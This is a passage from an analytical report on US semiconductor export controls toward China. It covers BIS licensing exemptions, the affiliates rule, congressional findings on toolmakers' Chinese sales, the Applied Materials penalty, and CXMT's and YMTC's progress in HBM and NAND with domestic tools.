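Even for Japan and the Netherlands, the exemption covers only tools that come under US rules through the new provisions. A Japanese machine with more than 25 per cent controlled American content would fall under the ordinary de minimis rule, and the exporter would need a licence to send it to a company on the Entity List.

The exemption depends mainly on where the tool ships from. An American-owned plant in Japan can qualify, but a Japanese company that ships from Malaysia loses the exemption for the more sensitive tools. This partly closes the gap in Japan's own controls that Japanese chemical companies used in 2019, because a toolmaker that moved production abroad could be subject to the US rule instead.

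BIS forecast that the December package, including its changes on memory, would add only 75 licence applications a year, so it did not expect to stop many sales through the licensing system. The exemption probably explains part of this low number, but companies may also not apply when they expect a refusal.

### One etching tool and three shipments

For example, a Chinese memory maker with a Footnote 5 designation might want to buy an etching machine for DRAM. The machine cuts the holes that form the data-storing capacitors, which are less than 40 nm wide at the opening and more than 30 times as deep as they are wide. BIS classes this kind of machine as a tool for both advanced and older fabs. In this example, the machine contains a chip made with American equipment, its US content is below 25 per cent, and no Chinese company owns the exporter.

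The machine needs a US licence if an American company ships it from its plant in Malaysia. Malaysia is neither on the exempt list nor in Country Group A:5, a wider group of trusted trading partners. If the exporter's parent company is American, BIS requires a licence to ship nearly every type of chipmaking tool from such countries to Footnote 5 companies.

The same machine exported from Japan needs no US licence, because Japan is on the exempt list. The exporter may still need a Japanese licence if the machine matches one of the three types of etching equipment that Japan has controlled since 2023.

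From South Korea, the machine needs a US licence unless South Korea has equivalent controls on it. South Korea is in Country Group A:5 but not on the exempt list, which puts it between the other two. BIS requires a licence from countries in this position only for the category of tool that includes this machine. The type of etching tool can therefore change the result:

| Etching tool for the same Footnote 5 fab | American company's plant in Malaysia | Japan | South Korea |
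|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts holes for through-silicon vias (countrywide list) | Licence, unless Malaysia has equivalent controls | No US licence | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Cuts narrow, deep holes for DRAM capacitors | Licence | No US licence | Licence, unless South Korea has equivalent controls |
| Older, general-purpose machine | Licence | No US licence | No US licence |

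Even before the new rules, BIS restricted what US persons could ship to advanced Chinese fabs, but an American company's subsidiary incorporated in Malaysia is not itself a US person. The new rules apply to the machine, regardless of which part of the company ships it.

BIS decides on licence applications case by case when a foreign-made tool that does the same job needs no US licence, unless the buyer's entry on the Entity List sets a different policy. The American company could therefore cite the exempt Japanese machine as a reason to approve its own. If BIS refused, the memory maker could order from Japan if Tokyo allowed it. For tools that a Japanese or Dutch company can supply, the American licence requirement may only move the sale to a competitor, as it could under the October 2022 rules.

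### Allied-owned fabs in China

BIS has given a separate kind of exemption to the South Korean and Taiwanese companies that own some of the advanced fabs in China. Unlike the 33-country exemption, which is based on where the tools come from, this one depends on who owns the fab that receives them.

BIS replaced the one-year authorisations it issued after October 2022 with a standing one called validated end-user status, which lets suppliers ship approved goods to a named company's sites without applying for a licence each time. Samsung and SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers, received this status for their Chinese plants, as TSMC later did for its fab in Nanjing. The companies could then plan repairs and new equipment without worrying that a permit would expire.

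The Trump administration ended the arrangement in 2025. *U.S. Replaces Open-Ended China Fab Access with Annual Licenses*, an account by the parts distributor IBS Electronics that draws on Reuters reporting, dates the BIS rule to 2 September. On 31 December, the rule removed Samsung's and SK Hynix's Chinese units from the arrangement, along with a plant in Dalian that SK Hynix had bought from Intel. TSMC's status for Nanjing ended at the same time. BIS said it intended to license what the existing fabs needed to keep running, but not capacity expansions or technology upgrades.

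In September the Commerce Department also proposed a yearly "site license" to South Korean officials, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025). Samsung and SK Hynix got annual approvals for 2026 just before their old status expired, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters in a report carried by The Standard, *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC received an annual approval for Nanjing, IBS Electronics reports.

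The approvals kept the fabs supplied through 2026 but made their future less certain. The companies must apply to Washington again to receive American tools in 2027 and every later year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear* (2025), even though chipmakers plan production lines years ahead. No approval for 2027 appears to have become public by early December 2026.

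South Korean toolmakers may need US licences for sales that their Japanese competitors can make without them, and South Korean memory makers need yearly US permission to equip their own plants in China. The US could use either requirement as leverage to press South Korea to adopt stricter export controls.

### What BIS has changed since

BIS made several substantive changes to the December 2024 rule on 16 January 2025, four days before President Biden left office. These changes are an exception to ChinaTalk's finding that BIS had made no substantive update to its tool controls since December 2024. Most of the amending rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), concerns chips, which may be why its changes for tools are easy to overlook.

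The largest change extended the Footnote 5 rule beyond the 16 marked companies to any fab in China that makes advanced-node logic or DRAM, whether or not BIS has listed its owner. Before this, a chipmaker could avoid the rule by producing through a company that BIS had not yet marked. The wider rule applies only if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, what the fab makes. BIS left out NAND memory, so the rule covers a NAND maker only if it has the Footnote 5 mark.

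BIS also corrected its definition of advanced DRAM. In December it had replaced the old 18-nm test with limits on cell area and memory density taken from an industry roadmap. It then found that the roadmap's figures did not match the chips manufacturers made at that level, so the definition left out some fabs BIS had meant to cover.

| Test for advanced DRAM | December 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
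| Memory cell area | Under 0.0019 square micrometres | Under 0.0026 square micrometres |
| Memory density | Above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre | Above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre |
| Through-silicon vias | No test | More than 3,000 per die |

The density test's size limit for a 16-gigabit die rose from about 56 square millimetres (16 / 0.288) to 80, so the test also covered larger and less dense chips.

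Two smaller changes made the rules harder to work around. BIS added controls on products that improve the resolution or overlay of DUV machines, which made it harder for a fab to upgrade a permitted machine. It also gave itself explicit power to notify individual companies, without first publishing a new rule, that their foreign-made goods fall under a foreign direct product rule and need a licence.

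After January 2025, most changes concerned who could receive tools, including the affiliates rule, which BIS issued and then suspended, and the withdrawal of the standing authorisations. The 33-country exemption has stayed the same. BIS's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*, which contains the list, still cites only the December 2024 rule as its source. ChinaTalk's finding also predates the November 2026 rule on the design and fabrication of advanced-node chips.

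## What Chinese chipmakers could still buy under the controls

The exemption for Japan and the Netherlands was one of several reasons Chinese chipmakers could keep buying foreign tools. The most detailed public evidence on this trade comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, which the House Select Committee on the CCP published on 7 October 2025. The committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on tools and services from the five largest toolmakers, 66 per cent more than in 2022. It did not allege that any of these sales broke the law.

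### How much the toolmakers sold, and to whom

Over 11 months the committee collected sales data from Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron, covering their financial years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. It also studied Chinese corporate records and showed each company the findings that concerned it. The committee assumed the companies' figures were accurate and combined them across financial years that end in different months, so the totals are approximate. The committee has kept the original documents private, so outsiders can't check the totals against them.

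China's share of the five companies' revenue rose from about 25 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2024. The 2024 share was 44 per cent at Tokyo Electron and 36 per cent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). State-owned enterprises accounted for 69 per cent of the five companies' Chinese revenue in 2024.

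Only part of the $38 billion relates to AI. The total covers sales to every kind of fab in China, including those that make simple chips for cars and appliances. It probably also includes sales to the Chinese plants of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, since the committee counted sales by fab location. The committee found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown little since 2020, while its share of the market for older chips kept rising. Most of the tools therefore probably went to production lines for older chips.

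The committee also measured sales to companies it called restricted, meaning those on at least one of three lists and their known affiliates. The lists are the Entity List, the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and a Treasury list that limits American investment. Only the Entity List requires export licences. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to companies that were already restricted, Tokyo Electron sold $1.23 billion, and the three American companies together sold $786 million. The total of about $5 billion was 13 per cent of all Chinese spending with the five companies.

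American sales to already restricted companies had fallen by 56 per cent since 2022, while ASML's and Tokyo Electron's had more than tripled. (A footnote in the report gives a 16 per cent rise for the Americans, apparently because the committee swapped two definitions there.) The committee concluded that US rules had put American companies at a disadvantage. This is plausible for Tokyo Electron, which competes with them directly. But ASML had the largest sales, and it mostly sells lithography machines, which no American company could have supplied.

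The difference between American and foreign sellers almost disappears if the count includes companies that Washington restricted only later:

| Sellers | Share of 2024 worldwide revenue from companies restricted at the time of sale | Share from companies restricted by February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam Research and KLA | 2% | 20% |
| ASML and Tokyo Electron | 9% | 19% |

Applied Materials is missing from the table because it supplied data on a different basis. The American companies mostly stopped selling to a Chinese chipmaker once the US government restricted it, but they sold it large amounts until then. At Lam Research, the share of Chinese revenue from companies that were already restricted fell from 29 per cent in 2023 to 7 per cent in 2024. The share from all companies restricted by February 2025 rose from 39 to 59 per cent, so the share from buyers that were not yet restricted but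 soon would be grew from 10 to 52 per cent. The committee suspected that these buyers were taking over the work of the restricted ones.

BIS also licensed many sales to SMIC under its 2020 policy, which presumed denial only for tools uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nm and below. Between January 2021 and late 2024, two toolmakers, which the committee did not name, filed 262 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 149, denied 27, and either returned the rest without a decision or had not yet decided them. The committee thought the approved tools were very unlikely to be of the advanced kind.

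On 16 April 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP published a second report, *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, on how Chinese companies obtain AI technology. Besides chipmaking tools, it covers legal purchases of AI chips, computing time rented abroad, orders placed with foreign chipmakers through shell companies, smuggling, and the copying of American AI models. It draws mainly on press reports and court cases rather than new company data. On tools, the committee found that China had been the world's largest market for four years in a row, and that penalties for breaking the rules were too weak to deter anyone.

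The April report is less reliable than the first. It says the memory maker YMTC is not on the Entity List, although the committee's October report correctly dates its listing to December 2022. It also says SMIC does not yet make advanced logic chips in volume, which is hard to reconcile with the 7-nm processors in Huawei's phones since 2023. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS acted in November 2026 on two of the problems the committee had described. It restricted the use of advanced chips in data centres that sell computing power to Chinese companies, and tightened the checks that chipmakers must make on chip designers. Neither change closed the gaps in the tool controls.

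### Tools below the technical thresholds

US countrywide controls cover more than three dozen types of tool that fabs need only for advanced chips. But an advanced fab also needs many tools that older fabs use, and an unrestricted Chinese buyer can import those freely from the United States.

The best-documented example is ASML's NXT:1980i series, older immersion machines that can make 7-nm chips with multiple patterning. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for them nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, while orders for the newer NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero because of export restrictions. China's share of ASML's unit sales of immersion machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024.

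About 70% of the 129 immersion machines ASML shipped in 2024, or about 90, went to China. That is more than twice the theoretical minimum of 40 that China would need for its target of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nm. Most of the buyers were supposedly fabs for older chips, and 28-nm plants do use these machines. The sales figures therefore show only how much advanced capacity China could equip.

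ASML told the committee that making 3 to 5 nm chips on its immersion machines would probably give "economically unjustifiable" yields. This point about cost is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to 7-nm chips, and the Chinese government has been willing to cover the cost of low yields.

The committee wanted BIS to control every tool that can process 300-millimetre wafers, whatever its performance. Existing controls depend on technical limits, such as a machine's accuracy, and a supplier can design a product that falls just short of them. A control based on wafer size would be much harder to get around, because every advanced fab uses 300-millimetre wafers. But many fabs that make chips with processes as old as 90 nm use them too, so the rule would affect a lot of ordinary production. The committee suggested that BIS could reduce the damage by letting suppliers continue to service existing older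 plants.

### Unrestricted fabs beside restricted ones

Controls on one company's fabs do not stop a sister company from buying the same tools. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, is on the Defense Department's list and faces BIS controls on advanced fabs. Changxin Jidian, a Beijing company that also belongs to Changxin Technology Group, was on none of the three lists when the committee reported. Four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT, and all five sold to Changxin Jidian. The committee argued that the two companies support each other's work in ways that defeat the purpose of the controls.

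Common ownership makes it easier to move engineers, know-how and perhaps equipment between the two companies, but the committee named no tool that had moved between them. Changxin Jidian was not listed, but some sales to it could still be illegal because BIS's rules on advanced-node fabs also cover unlisted companies.

Those rules depend on knowing what a fab makes, which is hard to find out. An inspection can take weeks or months to arrange with the Chinese authorities, and Chinese security staff escort the visitors, according to a letter from members of Congress quoted in the committee's April report.

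The House Select Committee on the CCP warned, for example, that Huali Microelectronics' fab in Shanghai might have all the tools it needed by the time governments agreed that it was advanced. Reuters had reported that the company was preparing a 7-nm line there. Huali was not on the Entity List, and US allies had not restricted it either. The committee overstated the legal gap, because an American supplier that knew about the 7-nm line would already have needed a licence, although Dutch and Japanese suppliers had no such general duty.

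### Affiliates and front companies

Chinese groups can also set up or use new companies that are not yet on a US list. In December 2022 BIS listed PXW, a fab in Huawei's network that belonged to an investment company owned by the Shenzhen city government. The same investment company owned two other chipmakers, SwaySure and PST, but BIS did not list them until December 2024. By then both were among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. Two months before the listing, the committee's leaders had written to the Commerce Department about the two companies' apparent links to Huawei.

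BIS tried to cover affiliates in general with a rule that took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule extended the licence requirement for listed organisations to any foreign company at least 50 per cent owned by them, directly or indirectly.

The rule adds listed companies' stakes together, according to the research firm Kharon. If one listed company owns 35 per cent of a chipmaker and another owns 15 per cent, the total is 50 per cent and the rule covers the chipmaker. If that chipmaker owns half of a second company, the rule covers that company too, although the listed companies' indirect stake in it is only 25 per cent. An exporter who knows that a listed company holds a stake but cannot find out its size must get a licence.

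The rule covers only companies below a listed one in the chain of ownership, not the listed company's owners or the other companies they control. Listing PXW would therefore not have covered SwaySure or PST unless BIS had also listed the investment company that owned all three. The rule also doesn't cover a company that a listed organisation controls but owns less than half of, though BIS tells exporters to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign.

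The rule best fits a subsidiary of a listed organisation. Kharon found tender documents showing that Huacore, a Chinese company owned by a listed organisation, was still receiving sophisticated chipmaking technology from Western companies in the summer of 2024. The documents do not establish that the technology reached the owner.

The rule was in force for only six weeks. After President Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea in the autumn of 2025, the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November. In exchange, China agreed to suspend the export controls on rare earths that it had announced on 9 October, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*. Rare earths are metals that many high-tech products need.

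The rule's suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but on 5 November BIS filed a notice extending it to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had signalled the extension in September, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. Wang (2026) reported in *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* that on 24 November the Chinese government extended until 27 January 2027 its own suspension of a near-total ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. The matching short extensions suggest that both governments are holding these measures in reserve for the negotiations.

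Even during the suspension, an exporter may not supply a listed parent through a subsidiary. BIS expects exporters who know of the connection to check that the goods will not end up with the parent. But they can sell without a licence to a subsidiary that will use the tool itself, unless another rule requires one. The committee wants Congress to write the 50 per cent rule into law by passing the STOP Shells Act, which would make it harder for a president to trade the rule away.

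### Parts for Chinese toolmakers

China could eventually do without foreign tools if its own toolmakers improved, and foreign parts help them improve. The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that toolmakers often buy half or more of their parts from other companies. A Chinese company that can import vacuum pumps, power supplies and optics can concentrate on designing the rest of the machine.

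BIS has put most Chinese toolmakers on the Entity List, so American companies need a licence to supply them. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that US allies had not restricted exports to these toolmakers. The allies control parts only if they are specially designed for tools under countrywide control. A Japanese supplier could therefore sell a general-purpose pump to a listed Chinese toolmaker, while an American supplier would need a licence.

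China's leading home-made DUV machine, for example, depends on German lenses, as Stanciuc described in 2026. There is little other public evidence on the trade in parts, because the committee got its sales figures from the five toolmakers, not from parts suppliers.

The committee was especially worried about SiCarrier, a toolmaker on the Entity List that shares a Shenzhen owner with SwaySure, PST and PXW. SiCarrier's subsidiaries work on etching, chemicals, optics and lithography, and one of them reportedly had a prototype DUV machine on trial at SMIC. The committee cited a Reuters report that SiCarrier was seeking $2.8 billion from investors in 2025. SiCarrier's sister fabs own American, Dutch and Japanese machines, which its engineers could study and test their own products against. The committee expected this to happen but did not document a case.

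In February 2026, leaders of two House committees asked the State and Commerce Departments to press allies for countrywide controls on all the tools and parts that China cannot make itself, India Weekly reported. Such a list would be harder to draw up for parts than for tools. A pump or a power supply can also go into machines unrelated to chips, and governments would have to update the list whenever a Chinese supplier caught up. The committee's October report proposed that BIS ask toolmakers in confidence which parts matter most and revise its list every year.

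### The Applied Materials shipments through South Korea

The largest known case of unlawful tool sales to China involves the American company Applied Materials. Between November 2020 and July 2022, it made or attempted 56 unlicensed shipments of ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, from South Korea to SMIC and its subsidiaries. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026), the company began building each machine in the United States, then sent it with the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary finished and tested the machine, then shipped it to China.

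Applied Materials argued that assembly in South Korea had changed the machines so much that they counted as foreign-made. The idea comes from customs law, where such changes determine a product's country of origin. BIS rejected it for export controls, holding that a machine remains American if production begins in the United States and the work abroad adds few or no foreign parts.

The shipments were worth about $126 million. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252.5 million, twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allows. It was the second-largest penalty BIS had imposed. The company also has to audit its compliance, and BIS can bar it from exporting for three years if it breaks the agreement. The employees responsible for the shipments have left, according to BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The Justice Department and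 the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without taking action.

Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to its "misunderstanding" of the regulations. But Manufacturing Dive reported that the company admitted the conduct in the settlement, and BIS pointed to evidence that it had tried to get around the rules after it was notified by letter in 2020 that it needed licences. The company might have obtained some of those licences, because ion implanters of this type were not on the countrywide list and BIS was approving more than half of the SMIC applications that the committee later examined.

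The shipments over those 20 months were worth about a third of 1 per cent of what China spent with the five toolmakers in 2024 alone. Undetected violations could add to that, but they would have to be enormous to match the legal sales.

In its April report, the committee argued that caps on fines leave companies with little reason to check their customers carefully. A fine of twice the value of the goods would strongly deter companies if they expected to be caught every time. In this case, more than three years passed between the last shipment and the penalty. Hiring more investigators might deter violations as much as raising fines. At a congressional hearing in November 2025, Kevin Wolf, the former export control official, supported adding enforcement staff, according to The Star's *‘Close the loopholes’* (2025).

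### How the industry answered

All five toolmakers told the committee that they complied with export controls or had procedures to ensure that they did. Some also attributed the rise in Chinese sales, as ASML had publicly, to old orders that they could fill once customers elsewhere cut back. This may account for much of the increase between 2022 and 2024, but it is irrelevant to whether the buyers should have received the tools.

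The committee replied that the toolmakers did not need China in the long run. It quoted ASML's Peter Wennink, who said in November 2022 that if China were shut out, "the fabs would be built somewhere else". Rick Wallace, the head of KLA, had made a similar remark a month earlier. China supplied about a quarter of the five companies' revenue at the time and 39 per cent by 2024, so a sudden ban would by then have cost them much more, at least until new fabs opened in other countries.

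In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, Reinsch (2024) raised the familiar objection that strict US rules push Chinese chipmakers towards domestic tools and suppliers in other countries. The committee's figures for Tokyo Electron are consistent with a shift to suppliers in other countries. The April report cites Chinese press reports that Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025, as the authorities pushed chipmakers to buy local equipment.

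The committee drew the opposite lesson from the growth of Chinese toolmakers. It noted that a 2015 Chinese government roadmap already called for domestically made immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. In its view, partial controls help Chinese toolmakers most, because the toolmakers can replace foreign machines one type at a time in fabs that otherwise run on the best equipment. A broad ban would force them to develop every type at once, with fewer working fabs to test their machines in.

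This argument is strongest for lithography, where Chinese toolmakers are furthest behind and a fab without imported machines could make little. It is weaker for cleaning and etching tools, which Chinese toolmakers already sell. If foreign suppliers had to leave those markets, the remaining fabs would have to buy Chinese tools, and the extra orders could make up for the toolmakers having fewer customers.

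## Deposition and etching tools and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC

Making memory chips depends heavily on etching and deposition, two of the steps in which Chinese toolmakers have advanced furthest. China's two main memory makers are CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND. CXMT is also trying to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese AI chip designers badly need. The two companies' progress is a good test of whether controls on non-lithography tools hold China back or mainly give Chinese toolmakers more customers.

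### Why AI processors need stacked memory

AI processors often sit idle while they wait for slow memory to deliver data. To generate each word or part of a word, a large language model reads many gigabytes of parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

HBM delivers data faster than ordinary memory because it has many more connections. A stack of HBM3E, the generation CXMT is trying to make, has 1,024 data lines, each carrying at least 9.2 gigabits a second, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026). Together they carry about 1.2 terabytes a second (1,024 × 9.2 / 8). An ordinary server memory module with 64 data lines at 6.4 gigabits a second carries about 51 gigabytes a second. Reading 24 gigabytes of parameters takes about a fiftieth of a second from the HBM3E stack and about half a second from the module.

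A thousand fast data lines would take up too much room and use too much power on an ordinary circuit board, so memory makers stack the DRAM dies, connect them with through-silicon vias and put the stack in the same package as the processor.

### How a memory maker builds a stack

The maker starts with a wafer of DRAM dies and goes through five further steps, though the order can vary.

| Step | What the maker does | Tools |
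|---|---|---|
| Etch the holes | Cuts thousands of narrow shafts part of the way through the silicon | Deep silicon etching machine |
| Line the holes | Coats the walls with an insulator, a metal barrier and a thin first layer of copper | Deposition machines |
| Fill the holes | Grows copper upwards from the bottom in a chemical bath, then polishes off the excess | Electroplating and polishing machines |
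| Thin the wafer | Fixes the wafer to a support and grinds its back until the copper is exposed | Temporary bonding and grinding machines |
| Stack the dies | Cuts the dies apart and joins each one to the die below | Die bonding machine |

A typical hole is about 5 micrometres wide and 50 deep. The etching machine switches rapidly between a gas that etches the silicon and one that coats the walls, so the hole gets deeper without getting wider. At 7 micrometres a minute, the speed above which BIS controls such machines, a hole takes about seven minutes. Grinding thins the wafer from about 775 micrometres to 50 or less, which makes it easy to bend and crack.

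Most makers join the dies with tiny solder bumps. A newer method, hybrid bonding, presses copper pads directly together, which leaves room for more connections but requires extremely flat and clean surfaces.

Small failure rates add up in a stack, because one bad die or joint can ruin all the others. If each of eight dies goes on correctly 99 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of stacks work (0.99 to the eighth power). If the success rate per die falls to 95 per cent, only 66 per cent of stacks work.

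### CXMT's first HBM3E

CXMT has sent samples of HBM3E to several Chinese AI chip designers and planned to begin limited production by about the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Its yield was 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix, the market leader. At those rates, CXMT has to start 2.3 to 3.5 times as many chips as SK Hynix to end up with the same number it can sell. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3.

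These figures come from two unnamed people, but they fit other reports. HardverFokusz.hu reports that trial production started in August, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* says mass production is possible in 2027. CXMT's HBM3E can therefore have contributed very little to the 240,000 Huawei chips with Chinese HBM that Epoch AI estimated for 2026.

HardverFokusz.hu also gives separate yields of 30 per cent for processing the wafers and 70 per cent for the later stages, or 21 per cent overall. If this is right, CXMT loses far more chips on the wafer than in stacking, so better bonding machines alone would not solve its yield problem. The site is a minor source, and the split needs confirmation. It also reports 3,000 through-silicon vias per layer, and BIS counts DRAM as advanced if a die has more than 3,000. The reported figure is rounded, so it is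 unclear whether CXMT's die exceeds that threshold, but the die could still count as advanced because of its cell area or density.

CXMT is going ahead because its customers have few alternatives. Since the US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, Chinese companies have turned to unofficial sellers, who can charge several times the normal price. Reuters reported that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20 to 50 per cent as memory became more expensive. As with SMIC's 7-nm chips, scarcity lets a manufacturer sell a product despite yields that would be ruinous in an open market.

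CXMT is much stronger in ordinary memory than in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It had 10 per cent of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and was the fourth-largest supplier. SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron took almost all the revenue from HBM. Samsung was already selling the next generation, HBM4, and sending customers samples of an improved version.

### CXMT's unpublished listing

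CXMT was not on the Entity List in June 2026, although the interagency committee that decides on additions had approved its listing in 2025. Reuters' *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action* (2026) found that the Commerce Department had not published that decision or the decisions on more than 100 other companies. At least 75 of the Chinese organisations awaiting listing worked on advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models. People familiar with the matter said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared raising tensions with China.

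BIS has added companies to the Entity List since then, but the seven in its notice of 23 November 2026 were in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Members of Congress have pressed for CXMT's listing since at least May 2025, when senators asked for it in a letter citing the company's progress in HBM (Office of Senator Schumer, 2025).

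CXMT is also challenging its place on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, which can cause it to lose government contracts. AsiaOne's *Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) reports that the department listed CXMT in January 2025, published a notice in February 2026 that it would remove the company, and withdrew the notice the same day. The department kept CXMT on the list in June. CXMT sued in August, denying any link to the Chinese military.

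BIS already restricts tools for any Chinese fab that makes advanced DRAM. Adding CXMT to the Entity List would go further, because exporters would need a licence for every US item they sent to the company and would not first have to work out what a particular fab made.

### YMTC and the deep holes in NAND

YMTC has been on the Entity List since December 2022. Its NAND chips have nevertheless reached 267 layers, more than twice the 128 at which BIS treats NAND as advanced, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *YMTC Prepares Shanghai IPO for AI NAND Pivot* (2026).

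Data centres use NAND in solid-state drives. Manufacturers increase its capacity mainly by adding layers of memory cells rather than shrinking each cell. The fab deposits a tall stack of alternating films, etches holes down through the whole stack and lines them with the materials that store data. A single etch therefore shapes cells at every level.

The films are 7 to 10 micrometres thick in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*. A hole about 100 nanometres wide through them is 70 to 100 times as deep as it is wide, compared with about 10 times for a through-silicon via. As the hole deepens, fewer of the charged particles etching it reach the bottom, and those that hit the walls make it bulge or bend. A hole that drifts sideways can run into its neighbour.

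Cryogenic etching reduces these problems by cooling the wafer far below freezing. The cold slows chemical attack on the walls, while the etching gas collects more readily at the bottom, where the particles strike, so the hole forms faster and stays straighter. Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make cryogenic etching machines. An early version of the MATCH Act would have banned sales of these machines to all of China, but lawmakers later removed that provision, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers*.

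A fab without the best etching machines can build the layers in two or more sections and etch each section separately. The holes in one section must then line up with those in the section below, and the extra steps raise costs, as they do in multiple patterning.

YMTC also makes the memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then bonds the two. Kwon (2026), in *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위*, credits this design with helping YMTC add layers using the equipment it already had. The company supplied 16.5 per cent of the world's NAND by volume in the second quarter of 2026, behind only Samsung and SK Hynix. By revenue it was fifth, because it sells fewer of the expensive drives that businesses buy. Although the Entity List may have slowed YMTC's growth, its share of NAND revenue rose from 9 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 14 per cent a year later.

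### YMTC's expansion into DRAM

YMTC plans to more than double its capacity. Its two fabs can process a combined 200,000 wafers a month. A third was due to open in late 2026 and should reach 50,000 a month in 2027, and YMTC plans two more. Reuters reported in April 2026 that each of the three new fabs would eventually process 100,000 a month, which would bring the total to 500,000.

Tom's Hardware reports that YMTC has reserved half of the third fab for DRAM. According to Wccftech's *China's YMTC Fires Back at US Chip Restrictions with Three New Fabs*, which relays Reuters' reporting, the amount of capacity for DRAM still depends on how well development goes. YMTC sent customers samples of low-power DRAM, the kind used in phones, and expected their response by the end of 2026.

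YMTC could later move into HBM, since it already bonds wafers in its normal production. XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker that YMTC controls, has bought equipment to package about 3,000 wafers of HBM a month and is developing its own process for through-silicon vias. If an HBM die is about as large as the phone processor in the earlier yield table, 600 fit on a wafer. XMC could then assemble at most 225,000 eight-layer stacks a month (3,000 × 600 / 8), and far fewer at yields like CXMT's. An AI chip usually needs several stacks. But YMTC would first have to make suitable DRAM in volume, which CXMT already does.

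### How far Chinese tools can replace foreign ones

YMTC's third fab is also a test of Chinese equipment. Since 2025, Chinese authorities have told companies seeking approval to build or expand fabs that at least half of their equipment must be Chinese. The rule is unpublished, but three people familiar with it described it to Reuters (*China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers*, 2025). Companies must show through their purchasing tenders that they comply. The authorities usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the rule for advanced production lines if no suitable Chinese tool is available.

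DIGITIMES reports that more than half of the tools in YMTC's third fab are Chinese, including some deposition tools. A NAND fab can meet the target more easily than a logic fab because it relies more on deep etching and deposition than on fine lithography. The reported rule doesn't seem to require a Chinese version of every tool, so YMTC can comply while importing all its lithography machines.

Naura is the largest Chinese toolmaker. Its rival Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (AMEC) had shipped more than 6,800 etching chambers by the end of 2025, according to Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*. One machine can have several chambers. The table, based mainly on Reuters' report on the 50 per cent rule, compares Chinese progress by type of tool.

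| Type of tool | Reported Chinese progress | Main foreign suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and resist removal | About 50 per cent self-sufficient, with Naura in the lead | Japanese companies |
| Etching | Naura's machines in use at 14 nm and on trial at SMIC's 7-nm line; Naura also supplies makers of memory with over 300 layers | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
| Deposition | AMEC's machine for filling contact holes with tungsten has passed mass-production tests | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron |
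| Measurement and inspection | AMEC has developed some tools | KLA |
| Lithography | Immersion machine on trial at SMIC in late 2025 | ASML |

CSIS thought that the tungsten tools on the first US list had no foreign substitute. AMEC's tungsten machine may be a substitute, depending largely on whether it can fill openings narrower than 40 nm, as those tools could.

ChinaTalk judges Chinese etching and deposition technology to be at or near the level that advanced chips require, though the machines may process fewer wafers an hour. This assessment may be too favorable for logic chips, because Naura's etching machines were still on trial at 7 nm in December 2025. Even a successful trial may not show that a machine can run for months at a good yield.

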